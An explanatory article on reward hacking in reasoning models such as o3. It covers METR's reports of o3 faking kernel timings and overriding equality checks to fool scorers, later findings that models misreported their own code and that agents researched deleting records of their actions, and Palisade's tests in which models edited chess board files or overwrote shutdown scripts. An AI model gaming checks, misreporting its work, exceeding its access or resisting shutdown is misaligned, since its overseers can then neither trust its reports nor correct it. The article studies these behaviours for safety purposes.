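# Reward hacking and specification gaming findings in reasoning models such as o3

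## How reasoning models are trained and why they may learn to cheat

Specification gaming is when an AI system scores highly on the stated measure of a task without doing what the developer or user intended. For example, a coding assistant might delete a failing test instead of fixing the program. The subject drew new attention in 2025 because of reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long train of thought before they answer or act. Much of that attention came from the work of two non-profit groups that test AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR reported that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025, cheated on programming and research tasks, and Palisade Research ran chess and shutdown tests. A common explanation is that the models learned to cheat in training.

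### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to improve the model's chain of thought, the text it writes for itself before answering or acting. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one try at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released o3 three months later. OpenAI has published few details of its training, so most public knowledge of the method comes from DeepSeek and academic groups.

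The method has the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly released language model, introduced. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer and then does the scoring. RLVR puts a checking program in its place. An attempt earns a fixed reward if the program verifies it and nothing otherwise. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the training to a short cycle, which looks like this with the grading written out as a step of its own:

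1. The developer chooses a task that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a function that has to pass a set of tests.
2. The model makes many attempts at the same task. Chance plays a part in each word it writes, so the attempts differ.
3. The program checks every attempt and assigns a reward, often just 1 or 0.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the better-scoring attempts become more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. Then the cycle starts again.

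*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Training ran for 10,400 rounds, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and its format, leaving the reasoning unconstrained in the hope that the model would find strategies no human had shown it. It did, but the same freedom also lets a model find shortcuts.

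### The update rule

The fourth step follows a rule called the policy gradient. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, give it as an average over many attempts. For a single attempt it comes to

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\bigl(R(x,y) - b(x)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the task and $y$ is one attempt at it, including the chain of thought. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are $\theta$, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change this attempt makes to them. The probability that the model, with its current parameters, answers task $x$ with attempt $y$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ gives the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. The reward is $R(x,y)$. In DeepSeek's version, the baseline $b(x)$ is the average reward of all the attempts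 at the same task. The step size is set by $\alpha$, a small positive number.

Researchers call the term in brackets, reward minus average, the advantage. The rule makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, regardless of how they earned their reward. The developer's intention affects the update only through $R$, the value the checking program returns.

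Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a moderately hard programming task. Five solve the task and pass the tests, five pass by using an exploit without solving the task, and 90 fail. The model then makes 100 attempts at a second task, which is too hard for it to solve. Two pass by using an exploit and 98 fail. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.10 on the first task and 0.02 on the second.

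| Task (invented) | Kind of attempt | Number | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Honest pass | 5 | +0.90 | +4.50 |
| Moderate | Pass by exploit | 5 | +0.90 | +4.50 |
| Moderate | Failure | 90 | −0.10 | −9.00 |
| Too hard | Pass by exploit | 2 | +0.98 | +1.96 |
| Too hard | Failure | 98 | −0.02 | −1.96 |

Training strengthens honest passes and exploits equally on the moderate task, but strengthens only cheating on the hard one. Without the exploit, all 100 attempts at the hard task would have scored 0, so every advantage would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing. Xu and Ding count such groups of attempts as wasted computation. If even one exploit works, training on the hard task teaches the model to cheat.

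DeepSeek also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, a measure of their spread, which makes rare passes count for more. Each exploit would then have a weight of 3 on the moderate task and 7 on the hard one. According to Lambert, many developers test their tasks beforehand and keep only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This filter would remove both invented tasks. But it relies on the same checker, so it would keep a task with 30 exploits in 100 attempts and no honest passes.

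The moderate task also favors the exploit if all 90 failures were honest attempts. Honest work then succeeded in 5 of 95 attempts, for a total of 4.5 − 9 = −4.5. The exploit succeeded every time, for a total of +4.5. A shortcut that always works can displace honest work that often fails, even when both earn the same reward for a pass.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this competition in real training runs on small models. In one task, the model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. If it answers "correct", it is rewarded without a check, so on a faulty function that answer is a bluff that always earns the reward. Call the bluff's reward $b$ (a different $b$ from the baseline above), the reward for a valid failing input $r$, and the model's chance of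 finding one $p$. The honest attempt then earns $pr$ on average, and honesty should survive when $pr$ is greater than $b$. Across seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school maths questions with "I don't know" as the safe answer, no run with $pr$ above $b$ ended with the model bluffing nearly everywhere. When $pr$ was below $b$, honesty usually collapsed, unless the model's honest attempts improved quickly enough during training to earn more than the bluff. On one of the logic tasks, with $pr$ at 95% of $b$, all four runs recovered and ended 68–85% honest. Four comparison runs rewarded the honest answer at random, with the same average reward at the start but no increase as the model improved, and honesty collapsed in all four.

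Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately left the bluff unchecked, so their runs provide little evidence of how often commercial training contains such a flaw. The runs do support the arithmetic, and they also show that getting better at the real task can make a model less likely to take the shortcut.

### How far a checking program can be trusted

Developers knew about this kind of problem when they adopted RLVR, and checking programs were partly a defence against it. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit such rewards during long training. A rule that compares an answer with the known solution offers much less to exploit. Lambert likewise describes models as robust to over-optimisation in maths and code, meaning that they can be trained without raising the score past the point where it tracks quality. Many developers were confident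 enough to drop a standard safeguard, a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

That confidence is better justified for the tasks R1 trained on than for later ones. On a maths problem or a competition exercise, the model submits an answer and has no access to the checking process. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. A model training as a coding agent, by contrast, runs commands and edits files in a working copy of a software project, and hidden tests then check whether it has fixed a fault. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists known ways to pass without fixing the fault: changing or deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or ending the program early with a signal of success. Sometimes the model can also find the fix in the project's history. Developers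 build many of these tasks by restoring a public project to its state before a fault was fixed, and if they leave the later history in place, it contains the fix.

Gui gave leading coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, after removing the projects' later history and cutting off network access. Nearly every model still searched for the finished fix. The models typically made an honest attempt first and began searching when it stalled, and they rarely searched on easier problems. This pattern fits the invented example. Gui infers that the models learned this shortcut from training tasks that leaked their answers, but the inference comes from examining finished models, without training any.

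### Specification gaming and reward hacking

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that the model's developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the evaluation function. Strictly applied, this definition excludes failed attempts to cheat, although some researchers, including Gui, count them.

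In the strict sense, "reward hacking" means exploiting a flawed reward during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a way to measure this by training a model on a number puzzle and checking both whether each attempt passes the tests and whether its arithmetic is right. An attempt that passes with wrong arithmetic is a hack. In the loose sense, reward hacking means any cheating on a scored task, even by a model whose training is over. Most of the 2025 reports use the loose sense. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* acknowledges this in a footnote, which explains that the model receives no reward for its scores on METR's tests.

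The warning matters for all the 2025 findings. When researchers test a finished model, they record the score but skip the fourth step of the cycle, so the model's parameters don't change and it gains nothing by cheating. Cheating in a test is therefore at most evidence of what the model learned in training. METR thinks the model learned to cheat for reward in training and kept doing so in tests because they presumably resemble the training tasks, though METR had to infer this from outside the company that trained the model. There are other possible explanations. A model might pick up the habit before reinforcement learning begins, while it is still learning to copy example answers, a possibility that *Countdown-Code* sets out to test. Or, as METR itself suggests, it might treat a test as a puzzle in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

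### Two precedents

Cheating of this kind is older than reasoning models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled a lagoon, hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

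In the second case, in 2024, OpenAI tested o1 on a hacking exercise whose target turned out to be broken. ZME Science reported that the model got around the broken test environment and obtained the answer in a way the designers had not foreseen. OpenAI judged the episode benign.

METR points out that the boat agent could not have known it was doing anything wrong, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. This is not true of o1 or o3, since a modern language model can usually describe what a user wants from a task and which ways of scoring well the user would object to. METR found that models that could do this, and that claimed they would never cheat, still cheated, so their cheating needs a different explanation.

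## METR's reports of o3 cheating on programming and research tasks

METR, based in Berkeley, California, measures how much technical work AI systems can do without human help. Developers sometimes give it access to models before public release. By 2026 this included the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A test can't measure a model's ability if the model tampers with its score, so METR's staff look for cheating and exclude any successful cases they find from the results they report.

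In spring 2025 METR ran o3 on two sets of tasks. HCAST has 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, each of which takes a skilled person between a minute and more than eight hours. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, such as making a program run as fast as possible. METR first reported the cheating in April, in a preliminary evaluation released alongside o3, and gave a fuller account in June. The June post mentions similar behaviour in o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had not measured rates across models, but its impression was that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier ones.

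### Two ways of fooling the scorer

In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scorer computes the correct answer, runs o3's kernel, checks that the two results match, and times the kernel. o3 wrote a function that searched back through the functions that had called it to find the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the measured time was close to zero. If the function found no stored answer, it ran a real kernel. o3 explained all this in a comment at the top of its code.

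In the other case, the scorer compared o3's result with the correct one. o3 skipped the compute-intensive calculation and returned a nearly empty object of the right shape and type. It also redefined "equal" for that object so that every comparison came out true, and the scorer recorded a perfect match.

Both tricks depend on o3's code running inside the same program as the scorer.

### How often o3 cheated

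METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a rate more than 43 times as high. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated at some point in every run. These figures come from an earlier version of o3 than the one OpenAI released. METR saw similar results with the released version and took its published examples from that version.

METR offers several possible reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench the model can read the whole scoring program, which makes the scorer easier to bypass and may also prompt the model to consider bypassing it. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, which could matter because in Gui's later tests, models took shortcuts mainly when honest work stalled. METR also ran the two sets of tasks with different scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results. METR did not test these explanations separately.

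METR also searched for cheating differently in the two sets, which could account for part of the gap. On RE-Bench, staff picked out abnormally high scores and read those runs. They found cheating in three families of tasks, and then read every o3 run in those families. This turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left no suspicious score. Looking for abnormally high scores doesn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail and no score can exceed 1, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's output and flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs.

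METR compared its two detection methods, an AI monitor and a search for high scores, on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five real cases of cheating: two caught by both methods, two by the monitor alone, and one by the search alone. Because neither method caught all five, other cases may have escaped both. METR concluded that its counts could be significant underestimates.

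METR also had to use some judgement about what counted as cheating. In many runs of one task, the model wrongly assumed that it had access to the answers to a set of contest problems and tried to read them. METR counted this as cheating because training might have instilled the habit. The definition from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues would exclude it because it requires a high score. METR left out another task, on which models often used forbidden operations, because it could not tell whether they were trying to get a better score or had forgotten the rule.

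With OpenAI's help, METR checked whether o3's private reasoning matched its open explanations. METR wrote instructions for a language model to estimate how likely a response and its chain of thought were to contain cheating. OpenAI ran this classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, then shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones from the rest. The flagged chains of thought did contain reasoning about cheating. They were terse and often ungrammatical but understandable, and the reasoning was very similar to what o3 wrote in its output. METR saw only 25 cases, so the check does not give an overall rate of cheating, but it suggests that o3 was not hiding its cheating at the time.

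### Whether o3 treated the tasks as puzzles

o3 may have regarded an exploitable scorer as part of the game, an explanation that METR raised and that could serve as a defence of the model. Some of METR's evidence fits this explanation, since on some tasks o3 reliably answered yes when METR asked afterwards whether its actions had matched the user's intentions.

After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. This shows that o3 could recognize the conflict when asked. It is weaker evidence about what o3 was considering when it made the plan, since the question draws attention to the user's wishes.

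METR also tested whether instructions in the prompt would stop o3 from cheating. It used a task called Optimize LLM Foundry, which asks for a faster version of a program that finetunes a language model. METR tried four additions to the prompt, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

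METR's human testers could earn more money by scoring higher, yet METR knew of only one case among them that resembled o3's exploits. The comparison is a little unfair to o3, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few did so.

A separate exercise from June 2025, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, adapted METR's test and others for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Again, o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

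Later models seem to respond more to instructions not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with and without warnings against cheating. The warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, so much of the cheating may have come from unclear rules. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more after a warning. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

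The puzzle explanation may therefore account for some of o3's cheating, particularly where o3 defended its actions. It fits Optimize LLM Foundry poorly, because a plain instruction there should have settled what the user wanted. METR expected o3 to notice that the research scenario was contrived, and could not rule out that o3 would behave differently in a situation it believed was serious.

### The warning about hidden cheating

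METR considered the cheating it saw relatively benign, because o3 was open about its methods and the programs it wrote usually failed in ways that a user would notice. METR was more worried about how developers might respond. It warned that using a monitor, usually another language model, to catch and penalise cheating during training might teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

In the invented task that was too hard to solve honestly, 2 attempts in 100 passed by an exploit and 98 failed. Suppose one exploit is blatant and the other subtle, and the monitor catches only the blatant one. The blatant exploit now earns −1, the subtle one still earns 1, and the failures earn 0. The average reward is 0, so the update rule gives the blatant exploit an advantage of −1 and the subtle one an advantage of +1. Training therefore discourages only the cheating that the developer can see and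 strengthens the rest.

METR cited an OpenAI finding that training models not to exploit a task can sometimes lead them to cheat in ways that are harder for a monitor to detect. METR thought that, in the worst case, a model might learn to leave all its undesirable reasoning out of its chain of thought, including reasoning unrelated to cheating. METR suggested using the monitor to find flaws in the scorer and then repairing them. A good repair removes the reward for every version of an exploit, including disguised ones, but someone has to notice the flaw first.

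METR also thought that training models to follow instructions might be enough to stop the cheating if developers extended it to more varied situations. Blatant cheating would become rarer under both this hypothesis and the hidden-cheating hypothesis, so METR said that evaluators would need to look more carefully for subtler cases if the obvious ones disappeared.

### What happened in 2026

Obvious cheating has become rare in some of the newest models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes reward hacking results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reward hacking test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The test counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should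 respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The figures for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating, average over 25 scenarios |
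|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These tasks differ from METR's, so the table can't show how far any model has improved on o3. The spread suggests that more capable models need not cheat often, but it doesn't show whether the low-scoring models cheat less everywhere or only where they suspect a test.

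*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 that used a honeypot, a test that deliberately offers the model a chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

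peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison covers a single environment, chosen because Fable 5.2 cheated on it. The added line may also have worked as a hint about what the user cared about, in which case the model was partly following an instruction. And even if Fable 5.2 does behave better when it expects a test, the experiment can't show that penalties in training caused this.

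The same post also describes behavior closer to what METR feared. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first, peralice thought the automatic grader was wrong about the Fable 5.2 runs it had marked as cheating, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, and the differences materially changed what its solution did. o3, by contrast, had described its exploits accurately.

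Anthropic's own tests give some reason to take awareness of testing seriously. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic used the model's internal activity to link its recognition of a test to a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look safer than it is.

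In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the models it tested did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models on cybersecurity tasks. Their cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike in the o3 cases METR examined, the models' chains of thought often contained no reasoning about the cheating, but this does not necessarily mean they were concealing it. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, decides when to write out its reasoning and rarely did so for the actions in question. AISI also thought that some models might have misunderstood the rules.

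Clearer evidence of attempted concealment comes from the same month, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents also extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their actions. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task as intended.

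## Palisade Research's chess and shutdown tests

Palisade Research tests AI agents and briefs policymakers on the results. Its *Help keep AI under human control* presents two findings from 2025. Some agents cheat at chess by hacking the computer the game runs on, and some resist being shut down even when told to allow it. In both tests, the model faced an obstacle to its task and could edit the files that controlled that obstacle.

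### The chess match

Palisade gave each model access to a computer and told it to win a game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The model played Black and submitted its moves through a small program. None of the models could beat Stockfish fairly, but the computer stored the board position in a file that the model could edit.

TIME describes a game in which o1-preview, the first public version of o1, was losing. In the scratchpad Palisade provided for its reasoning, the model wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the game file to give itself a dominant position, and Stockfish resigned. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that models also cheated by overwriting the game's program or by using Stockfish to choose their moves.

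o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 tried this without any hint from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, did so only after a nudge.

o1-preview hacked the game in all five of Palisade's first runs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*. In the larger study, which ran from 10 January to 13 February 2025, TIME reports that o1-preview tried to hack the game in 37% of its trials and R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its trials. Palisade said that o1-preview's hacking rate had dropped during the work, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's guardrails, and it left the earlier, higher rates out of the study.

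The August 2025 version of the paper gives revised figures, cited here second-hand from *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026). o3 hacked in 88% of its runs, and o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of its 123 runs. o3 never won a game fairly.

The results don't divide cleanly between reasoning models that hack and other models that don't. o1 and o3-mini, both reasoning models, never tried to hack, though Ward notes that both often failed to operate the game properly and so may not have got far enough to try. Accounts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet conflict. Ward reports that it hacked without a nudge, even with its reasoning mode off, but researchers who reran the test in June 2025 quoted a Palisade figure of 0%. Ward also says that the judges who classified the runs disagreed on up to a quarter of them.

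### Whether "win" permitted editing the board

Critics objected that Palisade never told the models to play fair, so in their view the study mostly shows that its instructions were poor. A programmer testing Stockfish might routinely change a game file, even though doing so in a tournament would be cheating. The model also had unusual access to the computer, a prompt that invited it to look around, and an opponent it could not beat. A person locked in a room with the same setup and told that winning was the only way out might reasonably decide that the chess was a distraction from the real puzzle.

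Palisade accepted some ambiguity but replied that chess has well-defined rules, that the models know them, and that most models did not tamper with the board when given the same prompt. The last point is weaker than it looks, since some of those models may not have thought of the hack.

Researchers can partly settle this by adding the missing rule. The June 2025 exercise that adapted METR's test for five models also reran the chess match. With the original prompt, o3 tried to hack in 72% of runs. With the sentence "Please don't cheat" added, the rate was 12%, and in another 24% of runs o3 planned or hinted at a hack without attempting it. For o1-preview, the rate fell from 16% to 0%.

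So the critics are right about most of o3's hacking, which one short sentence prevented, but they can't explain the remaining 12%. The exercise also included the opposite instruction, to win at all costs, which raised o1-preview's rate from 16% to 41% but barely changed o3's, which went from 72% to 76%.

In an October 2026 evidence review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies on three kinds of validity and reached a similarly mixed verdict on the chess study. They rated it "reasonable" on construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure) but advised caution on content validity (whether it covers the whole of the behaviour) and external validity (whether the result would hold elsewhere). They criticised the prompting, the small number of prompt variations and an imprecise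 definition of the behaviour. Overall, they labelled the study "weakly plausible", which in their scheme describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that the risk is real.

Uuk and colleagues classified the study as reward hacking in the strict sense, which is a slightly odd category for a test of models that had already been trained.

### The shutdown test

Palisade's other test gave the model a series of easy maths problems. The model fetched them one at a time and had to submit all its answers at the end. After the third problem, it received a warning that asking for the next one would shut down the machine. It could then finish only by interfering with the shutdown script, a short program stored on the same machine.

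Palisade ran two versions of the shutdown test, with and without a sentence in the prompt telling the model to allow itself to be shut down if the warning came. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025) reports the results below, from 100 runs of each model in each version.

| Model | Sabotaged the shutdown when told to allow it | Sabotaged it without that instruction |
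|---|---|---|
| codex-mini (OpenAI) | 12 | 30 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 7 | 79 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 3 |

o3 usually overwrote the script. Once it redefined a command that the script relied on, so that the command merely printed the word "intercepted".

Only the middle column shows models disobeying an instruction to allow shutdown, and codex-mini did so more often than o3. In the 79 runs, o3 had problems to finish and was not told what to do if the machine was about to shut down. Those runs don't show disobedience, but they still matter because a user may not think to mention shutdown.

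### Palisade's follow-up tests

Some readers blamed the prompt even when it included the shutdown instruction, because a model can't both finish the problems and let the machine shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, July 2025) addressed this objection by testing four clearer wordings. One told the model to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and the strictest added that this took priority over any other instruction.

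Clearer wording reduced shutdown resistance in OpenAI's models but often did not end it. Under one version of the wording, codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs. That rate isn't comparable with its earlier 12%, because Palisade had also changed the setup in ways that increased resistance.

The change with the largest effect was moving the instruction from the user prompt, the message from the person using the model, to the system prompt, where an application's developer puts standing instructions. After the move, the models Palisade tested disabled the shutdown more often. OpenAI trains its models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so the move should have made them more obedient.

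When the instruction to allow shutdown was in the user prompt, models often explained that they had ignored it to follow the developer's higher-ranking orders. Schlatter and colleagues suspected this was a rationalisation, since the same model resisted even more when the instruction came from the developer. Other explanations were false. One model said it had followed instructions to override the shutdown, when it had been told to allow it.

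A September 2025 paper extended the tests to newer models. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording again lowered resistance in most models without eliminating it. In xAI's Grok 4, resistance rose from 93% to 97%.

### A survival drive

One explanation for the resistance is that the models have some preference for staying in operation. To test this, Palisade told models that the machine hosted their only copy and that after a shutdown "you will never run again". Resistance rose substantially in every model tested. In a milder variation, Palisade asked models to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself", and resistance fell in o3 but not in the others.

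Schlatter and colleagues were cautious about the first result. The line is so melodramatic that the models probably recognised the situation as fictional, and a model may then act as the story seems to require.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more direct test. It built a similar setup for Gemini 2.5 Pro but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. A self-preserving model would have the same reason to resist as before. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs. The resistance in this setup therefore seems to require an unfinished task.

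### Unclear instructions

The DeepMind team favoured a more mundane explanation, that the models did not know which instruction took priority. The team varied the prompt and measured how often Gemini complied across 1,000 runs of each version. A run counted as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. Even looking around the files before complying counted as a failure.

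| What the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and the way to allow it is to keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |

Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, and Palisade would not have counted either as resistance. The 7% therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

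Palisade also read Gemini's chain of thought. When Gemini was told to allow shutdown but failed to comply, its chain of thought always included reasoning about finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. METR raised a similar possibility about o3, that the model treats the whole situation as a puzzle.

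With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting shutdown, making no attempts to avoid it over 500 runs. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, checked this for o4-mini in Palisade's setup. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

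DeepMind's wording worked when Palisade's did not. DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own setup and confirmed that they were less effective. This may be because DeepMind's version told the model how to comply. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped acting, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown.

Ambiguous prompts left room for either behavior, but ambiguity alone can't explain why o3 so often finished the problems instead of allowing shutdown. In Palisade's original tests, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 received the same prompts and never resisted shutdown, with or without the instruction to allow it.

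### A habit of finishing tasks

Palisade's preferred explanation for why some models resist shutdown is that they learn during reinforcement learning to prioritize completing tasks over carefully following instructions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model that stops halfway through a task has no finished work to be rewarded for.

A commenter under *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that reasoning models behave as if they were still in training, with a hidden grader at the end. If so, changing what the imagined grader rewards should make them accept shutdown. The commenter rewrote the prompt to say, roughly, that the model earned points for the user's task until a shutdown was imminent, and after that only if the shutdown happened.

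o3 and o4-mini then avoided shutdown in none of their 100 runs, and codex-mini did so in 1 of 100. Adding a line much like "you will never run again" made no appreciable difference, with at most 2 in 100 for any model. The commenter argued that a survival instinct that gives way whenever the current task requires shutdown is hardly a survival instinct.

The o3 result is the most informative of these, because the commenter had refined the prompt by trial and error on o4-mini and codex-mini. But the new prompt introduced points and also cleared up several confusions in the original, such as how to submit answers and what "task" referred to. DeepMind got the same result from o3 by stating the priority plainly, so the points may have been unnecessary. The experiment is good evidence against a strong survival drive, but much weaker evidence about whether the models imagine a grader.

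The habit of finishing tasks still explains the data best overall. It accounts for o3's high rate of resistance when no instruction mentioned shutdown, and for why models complied once the work was done and often said they had needed to complete the problems. It does not obviously predict that the system prompt would increase resistance, and Palisade said it did not know why this happened. Prompting a trained model also cannot show where a habit came from.

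### What Palisade and DeepMind agree on

Palisade and DeepMind disagree less than the headlines suggested. Both now attribute the resistance to shutdown largely to something like a drive to complete the task, and Palisade points out that it had offered self-preservation as only one hypothesis. They still differ on whether telling a model that shutdown takes precedence eliminates the resistance. Palisade found that DeepMind's wording did not do so in every model.

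Palisade doesn't consider that very important. With enough searching, a researcher can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and perhaps one that produces it, so it matters how hard the researcher had to look. Palisade says it found the first case of shutdown resistance on about its second attempt.

Readers still disagree about what the result means for more capable models. Their disagreement concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any final goal. Some see o3's behaviour as a small example, in which the model prevents the shutdown because it would stop the model from doing its task. On this view, the model needs no lasting wish to survive, because it can reach the same conclusion again with each new task. Slashdot's *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say* (2025)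 quotes former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, who expects models to have a survival drive by default for much the same reason.

Others find it reassuring that the goal came from the prompt and that a better prompt removed the problem. If developers can state in plain language which constraints take priority, and models comply, the worst outcomes look avoidable. DeepMind's team therefore classed the behaviour as an accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

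In the discussion of DeepMind's study, someone asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent, with no mention of shutdown, would have stopped the resistance. A defender of the study thought it wouldn't, because a model in such a strange situation wouldn't know what the user intended. If so, developers would have to anticipate each kind of unwanted behaviour and explicitly prohibit it, which weakens the reassuring view.

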